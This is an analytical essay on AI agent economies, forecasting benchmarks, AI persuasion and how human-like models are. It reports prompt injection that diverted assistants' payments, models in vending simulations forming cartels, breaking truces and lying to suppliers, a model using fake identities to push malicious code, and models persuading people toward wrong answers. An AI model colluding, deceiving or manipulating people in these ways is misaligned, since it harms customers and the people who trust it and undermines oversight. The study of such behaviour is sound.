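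Suppose Ana values the flat at 300 dollars more than her second choice, and Ben values it at 200 dollars more than his. If Ben's agent withdraws in return for 250 dollars from Ana, both gain.

The agents first have to identify each other. Each has a decentralised identifier, which is a name linked to a cryptographic key, and signs its messages with that key. Ana's agent can then check that a message really came from Ben's agent, but it cannot tell how many other names Ben's agent uses. The simplest identifiers need no registration, so Ben's agent could take the 250 dollars, withdraw, and bid again under a new name. The design assumes that parties can be counted, as people can. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests making this possible again with "proof of personhood", a credential showing that a unique human stands behind an account. An iris scan or a network of people who vouch for each other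 could establish this. The landlord could then accept one bid per person, however many agents that person runs.

Ben's agent also needs authority to act. Under the design in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Ben signs a credential that names the agent, lists what it may do and expires at a set time. He can revoke it early if the agent misbehaves. If the agent hires a second agent, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero would let it pass on only the permissions the smaller task requires. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol, keeps final authority over money with a person. These rules depend on business moving slowly enough for the person in charge to notice a problem. An agent might sign thousands of deals before Ben read the first alert, so an automatic spending limit would protect him better than the right to revoke.

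Next, Ana's agent looks up the other agent's reputation, which could be a tamper-proof record of completed tasks or a collection of signed references from past partners. References for particular skills are harder to game than a general record, which an agent can keep perfect by accepting only easy jobs. A person has to live with the reputation they earn, but Ben could replace his agent's model overnight and keep the agent's name and record.

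Then the agents negotiate. People often settle because haggling takes time, but two agents could exchange thousands of offers in a second. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls this "high-frequency negotiation", after high-frequency trading, in which programs react to share prices faster than people can. Researchers think such programs caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices. The paper also cites early studies suggesting that more capable assistants get better deals for their users. If Ana has the better agent, she might pay 205 dollars instead of 250. Giving everyone the same amount of agent currency would help, but a better agent would still spend it more effectively.

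Ana's payment goes into a smart contract, a program that holds funds and releases them when a condition is met. The condition could be the landlord's signed confirmation that Ana has the flat and that Ben has no other bid. Ben's agent also deposits a bond. The deal counts as complete unless Ana's agent challenges it within a set period and deposits a matching bond. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. Errors found later still damage the agent's reputation.

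Like prison and shame, a bond relies on sanctions hurting, but it assumes less than they do, since the agent or its owner only has to want the money back. The inequality for when an AI respects property also gives the size of the bond needed, with the gain from cheating as the prize, the bond as the penalty and no future trade at stake. For a gain of 50 dollars, a bond of 12.50 is enough if the panel catches four cheats in five. If it catches one in a hundred, the bond must be 4,950 dollars, far more than the booking is worth. The system therefore depends on adjudicators who can keep up with the agents they judge.

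Longer chains of agents make it harder to say who is responsible. If Ben's agent hires another agent that makes a mistake, Ana's agent claims against Ben's, which claims against the one it hired. To stop responsibility from disappearing, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

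### Hadfield's case for shared norms

No contract covers every situation, and people fill the gaps with norms. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025), an economist who studies legal systems, argues that developers make a mistake when they train a model on individual preferences or write a constitution for it to follow. Hadfield thinks human groups depend on shared judgments about what is acceptable. Institutions, from conversations around a fire to supreme courts, settle the doubtful cases, and a constitution would settle very little without judges to interpret it.

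A person new to a community could work out its rules by watching. Hadfield wants AI to have the same "normative competence", and thinks it should watch what bystanders punish. In 2025 Hadfield's laboratory was testing whether AI agents that attend to punishment are better at recognising which institution a group follows, and whether they can detect "silly rules", which have no direct benefit but help to hold a group's system of norms together.

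This approach copes with change better than a fixed list of values. But norms work among people partly because people need their group and suffer if it excludes them. An agent that trades mostly with other AIs would also learn the norms of those AIs. If none of them punished price-fixing, a normatively competent agent might reasonably conclude that price-fixing was acceptable. Hadfield proposes digital institutions to tell AI what human norms require. But by Hadfield's account, an institution has authority only because the members of a group expect each other to follow it. Agents might have no such expectation about an institution that people built for them.

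### An experiment with customers and restaurants

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market to see how well agents trade. Most of the team worked at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 assistants acted for customers and 300 agents acted for businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received proposals and paid for one. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as empanadas and free parking. The customer's gain was

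U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is twice the average price of the items, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a meal costs 20 dollars on average, buying it at that price gains the customer 20 dollars, and buying it from a restaurant without the required parking loses 20.

When the assistants received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Results were worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

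When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, which may explain some of its decline. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they were shown.

The assistants also usually took the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model, and some models never waited for a second. Bansal and colleagues say this gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though in GPT-4.1's best case it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, which is only a 4.5-fold advantage. Taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't hurt the customer at the time, but it does later, when businesses learn to invest in speed instead of better food. A market could prevent this by holding all proposals until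 a deadline and then showing them together.

Some businesses tried to manipulate the assistants with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or hidden text posing as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the manipulator. In this market, the stronger models were harder to cheat but not reliably better at comparing offers. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be more patient.

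### An experiment with competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, studies what happens when agents compete over longer periods. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with 500 dollars and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers, some of them adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The model is scored only on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another.

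The July 2026 round included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, the agents knew their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

According to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), three sellers were each buying drinks at 1.50 dollars a bottle when one of them, Sol, proposed that nobody sell for less than 2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to 2.14. This reduced its profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64, but it would sell three times as many bottles if every customer chose the cheapest machine.

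If cheating ended the agreement for good and led to a price war without profits, a seller would do better to keep the agreement as long as it valued each day's profit at more than two thirds of the previous day's. Any business planning for a whole year should meet that condition. Yet TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, against two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the American competition law, but later proposed price floors and dividing up the products.

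These broken promises had some benefit, because customers gain when a cartel falls apart. The three sellers could have enforced their price floor with the bonds and automatic payments from Ana and Ben's booking. Tools that help agents keep promises also help them keep illegal ones, so someone would still need to detect and block such contracts.

Other rounds show no steady relation between ability and honesty. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported that in April 2026, GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers. That account relies on a post by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and so had an interest in the result. A month later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors but also earned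 less. Then Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

Stronger models have generally made more money for their owners. Whether they make the market work better for anyone else seems to depend more on their training and on what the test rewards than on their strength. An agent with a human manager, a legal department and customers who can complain might behave differently from one scored only on its bank balance.

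### What copying does to reputation, votes and competition

These experiments used a fixed number of agents, each with its own machine or customer. Real agents may be harder to count. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a test by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code.

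Copying AI models could make reputation more informative in one respect. If a model has handled 10,000 bookings well, a new copy with the same instructions is much more predictable than a new employee. But a different owner may give it different instructions, so a useful record would have to cover both the model and the owner. Punishment is harder, because an owner can drop an identity with a bad record and start again with a clean one. A market can demand large bonds from newcomers, but honest newcomers then have to post them too.

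Voting among agents can fail in two ways. First, an agent with a thousand identities can outvote everyone else. Proof of personhood would prevent this. Second, even when every vote is legitimate, shared errors make a majority less reliable, just as they do an average of forecasts. If eleven adjudicators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 98.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they are copies that always err together. One method that Tomašev and colleagues consider pays the adjudicators who side with the majority. If the adjudicators were identical copies, this method would pay them even when they were all wrong.

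Copying also undermines equal budgets. If every person receives 100 units of agent currency, someone with nine fake identities gets 1,000. Even without fake identities, copying could weaken competition between sellers, because copies of one model with the same data may choose similar prices without communicating. A regulator looking for an illegal agreement might find none.

### Whether AIs could coordinate more cheaply than people

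Some writers on AI safety expect AIs to coordinate with each other far more cheaply than people can. A company can give a million copies the same goals and update them all at once, which no government can do with its citizens. Two AIs with different goals might also merge them. If their goals are functions U₁ and U₂ that score every outcome, they could build a successor that maximises

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

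where the weight w reflects their bargaining power. The successor would have no reason to fight itself, so large conflicts might disappear, and with them the need for many laws and norms.

Today's models do not have goals written as explicit functions. Even if future ones did, they would have to agree on w, and each would gain by exaggerating its strength or misstating what it wants. People often fight because they disagree about who would win, and AIs could disagree about that too.

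Hanson has made the more general reply that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite poorly. They also need to know that their values match, know that the others know it, and have a way to divide up the work. If a thousand copies all want to finish the same thousand tasks and each picks one at random, about 368 tasks will remain undone while several copies work on the same one. A numbered list would solve this, but it is already a small institution. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a Harvard project that uses a market-inspired system to organise teams of AI agents, so even a team of AIs may need something like prices.

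Copies may not share the relevant goals anyway. Ana's agent and Ben's agent could be the same model and still try to get the flat for different people. Cooperation also doesn't guarantee success, since an agent that takes the benefits without contributing its share can do better than those that contribute, unless the others can exclude it.

These replies show that coordination among AIs would not be automatic, but not that it would be as hard as coordination among people. Copies can send each other a numbered list almost instantly, and software can check whether each copy did its task. Easy coordination among AIs would be a problem for people if the AIs found people too slow to include in their deals.

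### Protocols that could scale with ability

Some of these protocols need a person to understand what an agent has done, while others need only a computer to check it. The second kind is more likely to keep working once agents surpass people. For example, a zero-knowledge proof lets an agent show that a program ran correctly on some data without revealing the data. Even an agent smarter than people cannot produce a valid proof of a false result unless it breaks the cryptography or finds a flaw in the software.

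| Protection | If agents greatly outnumber people | If agents are much more capable than people |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each important deal | Fails, because people run out of time | Fails when the person cannot judge the deal |
| Reputation | Works only if new identities are costly | An agent may behave well until cheating is worth enough |
| A human panel settles disputes | Fails if disputes multiply | Misses more cheating, so bonds must grow |
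| Proof of personhood | Works | Works unless agents can buy, steal or talk people out of credentials |
| Automatic spending limits | Work if the limit covers all of an owner's agents together | Work if the software is secure |
| Machine-checked proofs | Work | Work for whatever the contract states precisely |

Tomašev and colleagues would keep dividing every task until someone can check each part, and would not delegate a part that nobody can check. Much of the booking could meet this standard. A computer can confirm that the payment arrived and that the registered bid has gone. It cannot confirm that Ana will like the flat, and it has to rely on the landlord's word that the flat exists. The code may also have bugs, as did the proof checker that AI agents exploited at the simulated mathematics conference.

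A precise contract could also specify the wrong thing. If Ana's agent writes a condition that she does not understand, the software will enforce it exactly, and a proof that the agent complied will not help her. Requiring a proof also has no effect unless a person or a program can withhold the money when the proof is missing, so people need to keep control of the accounts and the computers that run the contracts.

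## Experiments in forecasting and persuasion, where a human-level limit was predicted

People who control the accounts and computers that AI agents use can still lose out if an AI talks them into a bad decision or foresees events much better than they do. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

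If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are already close to the limit set by chance, AI may match people at these tasks but should not greatly outperform them. The result also matters for safety, since they expect AI to be easier to control "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". The weak point of both predictions is the word "meaningfully", because Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they do not know how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as overconfidence in forecasting or impatience in persuasion. It is therefore unclear whether an AI that won arguments only because it never got tired would count against them.

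### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score punishes confident mistakes most. For a forecast of 70%, it is

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not

ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, converts the average Brier score B into an index:

100 × (1 − √B)

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported forecasting scores on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. In the autumn, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. General-purpose models with no special tuning scored a little over 61.

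All of these scores are closer to the score for guessing than to a perfect 100, but 100 may be impossible to reach. Suppose every question concerned an event with a true probability of 89%. A forecaster who knew this and always answered 89% would have an expected Brier score of 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.098. This gives an index of 68.7, almost exactly the superforecasters' score. The index can rank forecasters, but it can't show how close any of them is to the best achievable score.

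### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, which uses two equally weighted kinds of yes-or-no question. A program generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgment about one-off events.

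In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model on a sample of 200 questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still had them ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' index on market questions at 80.3 and the best AI's at 75.8.

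Three months later, in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that an AI system had ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions for the first time. The system, built by the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. On the overall score, a statistical test could not distinguish the superforecasters from this system (p = 0.41) or from entries by xAI (p = 0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). The differences could easily be due to chance, but this does not show that the forecasters are equally good. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

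The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but it concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection to the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticism of the method is reasonable. It adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and not in teams, with about eight people on each question. Good Judgment assigns at least 16 forecasters to a basic order, and they can update their forecasts.

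The benchmark may also be unfair to AI because it compares one AI with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any single member. A comment on an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post raised this objection. It was a good objection to the early results, when most entries were single models, but it is weaker now that the leading system combines several models.

Market questions have a further problem, because a forecaster who can see the market price can copy it. When the ForecastBench team gave GPT-4.5 the prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their similar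 scores on these questions may therefore reflect the quality of the market price more than their own skill.

### Forecasting tournaments

The forecasting site Metaculus gives people and AI the same unresolved questions. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records ("Pros") compete as a team against the ten best bots, which Metaculus selects by their results on other questions. The Pros have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answer in the last hour and a half and cannot see the Pros' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

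100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability that the Pros gave. Zero is a draw. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

The scores through spring come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer scores are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The summer interval in the table follows from the reported p-value of 0.935.

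| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The spring tournament, with 99 shared questions, gives the best evidence of how large an AI lead could be. Even at the top of its interval, the bots would have assigned only about 2.4% more probability to the actual outcomes than the Pros did. The summer average is closer to zero but less precise, so it does little to narrow the range.

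Individual Pros have done better against bots than the team scores suggest. In the spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot, and in the summer four did. Bots, like people, forecast better in small teams, but adding more bots soon stops helping. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08 because the group included many weak forecasters.

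AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He still compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. Luck also matters a lot in a short contest. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with substantial random noise in its predictions beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

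Some earlier claims of superhuman forecasting are less convincing than the live results because they came from tests on events that had already happened. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, questions such tests because a model may find or remember the answer.

### Has AI beaten trained people at geopolitics?

None of these headline scores measures geopolitical forecasting separately. ForecastBench includes questions about both armed conflict and share prices, and the Metaculus questions range from elections to Tesla deliveries. An AI could match the Pros overall by doing better on numerical questions and worse on political ones. In the spring, the bots scored 3.47 on numerical questions and −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, but Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

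There are plausible reasons to expect either result. Good Judgment thinks AI will struggle where data are sparse and conditions are changing, as they often are in a political crisis. De Neufville used to put more weight on judgment in such cases, but now suspects that people often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long. For one question, an AI agent read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board, which few human forecasters could do in half an hour.

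The prediction also allows the human team to use simple automated tools. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. A language model is arguably more than a simple tool, but if it counts as one, human teams can improve along with the AI, and the prediction becomes much harder to refute.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has not been refuted so far. Some critics declared it false when AI overtook the general public, but members of the public are not trained forecasters. Matching trained people does not refute it either. The prediction has not yet been tested on geopolitical questions alone, against a full team with tools.

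These tests leave out much of what a decision-maker would want from a forecast. A government choosing a policy needs to know what would happen with and without it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier. Experts Alexander consulted in November thought AI had probably not caught up with the best superforecasters on these questions.

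### Changing people's opinions

Persuasion has no equivalent of the Brier score. Researchers usually measure it by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, or by comparing them with people who had no such conversation.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 Americans took part in short online debates against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic personal information about the person they were debating, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, it was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without it, GPT-4 did about as well as people. The human opponents had no special training, and the experiment measured opinions straight after the debate, so it shows a short-term advantage over ordinary people.

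*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments on what makes AI persuasive and how long the effect lasts, covering 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at first. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, far more than personalising the arguments did. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

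These experiments did not compare the models with human persuaders, so they can't show that AI is more persuasive than a professional campaigner. They do show that developers can make a model considerably more persuasive by training it to persuade. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuasion is already at a fixed limit, at least for stated opinions.

### Getting people to act against their own interests

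Narayanan and Kapoor think that most persuasion experiments are weak evidence about whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous, because people lose nothing by agreeing with a statement. They criticise *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

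*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the prediction. Some of its 1,242 participants took a quiz that paid more for correct answers. A human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers followed Claude's suggestion 67.5% of the time and a human's 59.9%. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the quiz takers' accuracy fell and they earned less.

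The people who followed bad advice acted against their own interests without knowing it, because they thought they were choosing the answer that would pay. If Narayanan and Kapoor count deception as persuasion, the experiment is evidence against their prediction, though the stakes were small and the persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained ones. If they mean that people must knowingly act against their own interests, the experiment does not test the prediction.

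Real cases involve higher stakes than experiments but offer no comparison with human persuaders. News reports have linked chatbots to several suicides, including those of a fourteen-year-old and a Belgian man, but it is hard to know how much the conversations contributed or whether a manipulative person would have had more influence. Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code approved under false identities is closer to what safety researchers fear, but one attempt cannot show that an AI is more persuasive than a skilled human fraudster.

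AI's ability to persuade people to act against their own interests has therefore hardly been tested against that of trained humans. In a fair experiment, researchers could pay people to guard a password, dock a meaningful part of their pay if they gave it away, and compare how well AI and professional negotiators got them to reveal it. The guards would need to know about the penalty, and researchers would have to decide in advance whether to allow lying. Because this test would be far safer than real sabotage, it might underestimate how firmly people resist when the harm is serious.

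### Chance, or the limits of current models

AI could match the best human forecasters because chance prevents anyone from doing better, or because AI is still improving and is only now passing the human level. If chance is the limit, scores should level off near the human level, even with better models and more research. Otherwise, they should keep rising.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters are still short of the limit. Metaculus ran eight models in two versions, and the version that did more reasoning was more accurate every time (p = 0.004). All of these bots ranked below the leading ones, so this shows only that ordinary bots have room to improve. De Neufville notes that agents still can't read some web pages that people can, which should be fairly easy to fix. And if superforecasters would do better in proper teams, as Good Judgment argues, their score on ForecastBench is below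 what people can achieve. On the other hand, 527 forecasters did not clearly beat market prices, which is what one would expect near a limit. But that could be the limit of public information, which an AI with better sources might exceed.

The difference matters for keeping AI under human direction. If chance sets the limit, a good human team could keep checking an AI's forecasts, and the AI would have no great advantage in predicting the outcome of a conflict. It would still be faster and cheaper. De Neufville says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and Alexander says a superforecasting team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. An AI with no better foresight than people could therefore examine a thousand plans while they examined one. It could also make its own forecasts come true. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's observation that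 the only certain way to know where a person will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. Tournaments do not measure this ability, because forecasters have almost no influence over the events they predict.

If the limit applies only to current models, a plan that relies on people matching AI at forecasting might stop working with the next release. Developers would have to test each new model before giving it more authority, and compare its forecasts with new human forecasts rather than a record from 2024.

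A limit on persuasion would offer less protection than it seems to, because an AI can make many attempts. Suppose it has a 1% chance of talking any one employee into revealing a password. If its copies approach 300 employees and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gives in is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If two employees must agree before anything happens, and they decide independently, the chance of persuading both is 0.01%. Across 300 pairs, the chance of at least one success is only about 3%. This protection depends on each person being hard to persuade. An AI that could persuade half of the employees would succeed with a quarter of the pairs, so it would probably need only a few attempts.

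## Experiments and incidents that show how human-like AI behaviour is

A rule that two employees must agree before anyone releases a password works because two people rarely make the same mistake at the same moment, but two copies of one AI easily could. Courts, firms and markets depend on many similar facts about how people behave. For example, people fear punishment, and a few will report a colleague who breaks the law. AI may share some of these tendencies because it learns from text that people wrote, but its training and circumstances also differ from a person's in ways that could matter a great deal.

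### Why an AI might behave like a person

Developers first train a language model to predict how a piece of text continues. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue that this forces the model to learn about people. To continue a story in which a man has to write a reference for a friend who wants the same job as he does, the model must keep track of what both of them want. It learns to write a huge range of characters. Developers then reward helpful and harmless replies in a second stage, post-training. Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

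Their best evidence comes from training with strange side effects. Researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to say that they wanted to harm people. The code had nothing to do with harming people, but a programmer who secretly puts flaws in a customer's software is more likely than most to be malicious. When the training examples included a request for insecure code, the side effect disappeared. This makes sense if the model is learning what sort of character it plays, since writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice.

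Some AI behaviour is hard to explain unless the models are human-like, because developers had no obvious reason to train for it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

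But an AI that resembles the characters in human writing does not necessarily resemble people, because those characters include killer robots. When Anthropic's researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI taking over the world.

Models also make mistakes that few people would make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 while solving much harder problems correctly. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model's limited ability to portray its character, much as a novelist who is bad at arithmetic might write an accountant who gets sums wrong. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it could be used to explain away almost any strange behaviour.

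### Why it might not

Developers increasingly reward models for results, such as a program that passes its tests. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go without seeing any human games, so a system can learn to pursue a goal skilfully from reward alone. A language model might learn some of its behaviour this way too, on top of the characters it already knows.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI's behaviour the Assistant character explains. An alien agent might be playing the Assistant for its own ends. The model might instead be like an operating system, with no aims except those of the characters it runs. Or there might be a simple mechanism that selects whichever character keeps the user talking longest, in which case the system would pursue the user's attention even if none of its characters wanted it.

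In one experiment, a user's message offered a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a repugnant one if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the user's own text about how the coin fell, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the same model gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences thus affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This suggests that the character and the system around it are not cleanly separate, though it falls well short of showing a hidden agent.

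Other differences do not depend on what the model learns. All instances of a model share the same weights, the numbers set by training, so their dispositions are more alike than those of any group of people. Operators can also start another copy whenever one stops, so the end of a single run is not much like death. Human writing offers little guidance on how to behave in this position. Marks and colleagues note that fiction rarely shows characters who are comfortable having no lasting memory, or who can coordinate with many copies of themselves, and they suggest adding stories about such characters to the training data.

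### Imitating particular people

In the most detailed test of resemblance, an AI tried to imitate individual people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to answer as each participant had, without seeing that person's answers.

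| Source of the prediction | Survey answers that matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| AI with the person's demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| AI with the person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

A score of 72.8% sounds close to the 79.5% that people achieve when they repeat their own answers, but anyone can get 59.3% by always guessing the most common reply. The share of the remaining gap that the AI closed was

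(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

When the AI had only demographic data, it closed about a twentieth of the gap. Two hours of conversation therefore give the AI a lot of information about a person's opinions that age, sex and politics do not.

The interviews did not help the AI predict people's choices in the games. It did about as well as someone who predicted the average choice for everybody. Its simulated players favoured whatever earned the most money more than the real players did. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' choices, its simulated players were too generous instead. These errors are a serious weakness for anyone who wants to predict how people will respond to incentives.

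The simulated people were also too much alike. With demographics alone, the standard deviation of their answers was 70% of the real figure, rising to 87% with interviews and surveys. In five published psychology experiments, the simulations overstated the effects, typically by a factor of 8.2 with demographics and 4.9 with the fullest information. They were good at ranking the five effects by size. An official who used them to compare two warning letters might well pick the better one, but would probably greatly overestimate its effect.

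AI predictions about groups are similarly mixed. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a specialised AI system scored 84.3% on predicting the direction of differences between groups, against 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. A prediction of no difference earns half a point, so a system that always predicted no difference would score 50%. On new questions, the specialised system was less accurate than general-purpose Claude models.

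All this shows that AI has learned a great deal about people, but not that it behaves like them when nobody asks it to.

### Games without a character to imitate

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games as themselves. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Salib and Goldstein's exchange without courts. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

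People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round experiments, near the middle of the models' range. The comparison is rough because most of the models' games had many rounds. A model's human-like score is also weak evidence about AI in general, because two models can differ by 70 percentage points in the same game.

The last round is more revealing because nobody can punish a betrayal after it. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in that round, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth and last. A trading partner who judged it by the first nine rounds would have been badly wrong about the tenth. Salib and Goldstein's hope that trade can keep the peace depends on nobody expecting a last round, and that condition matters for a player like Gemini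 3 Pro.

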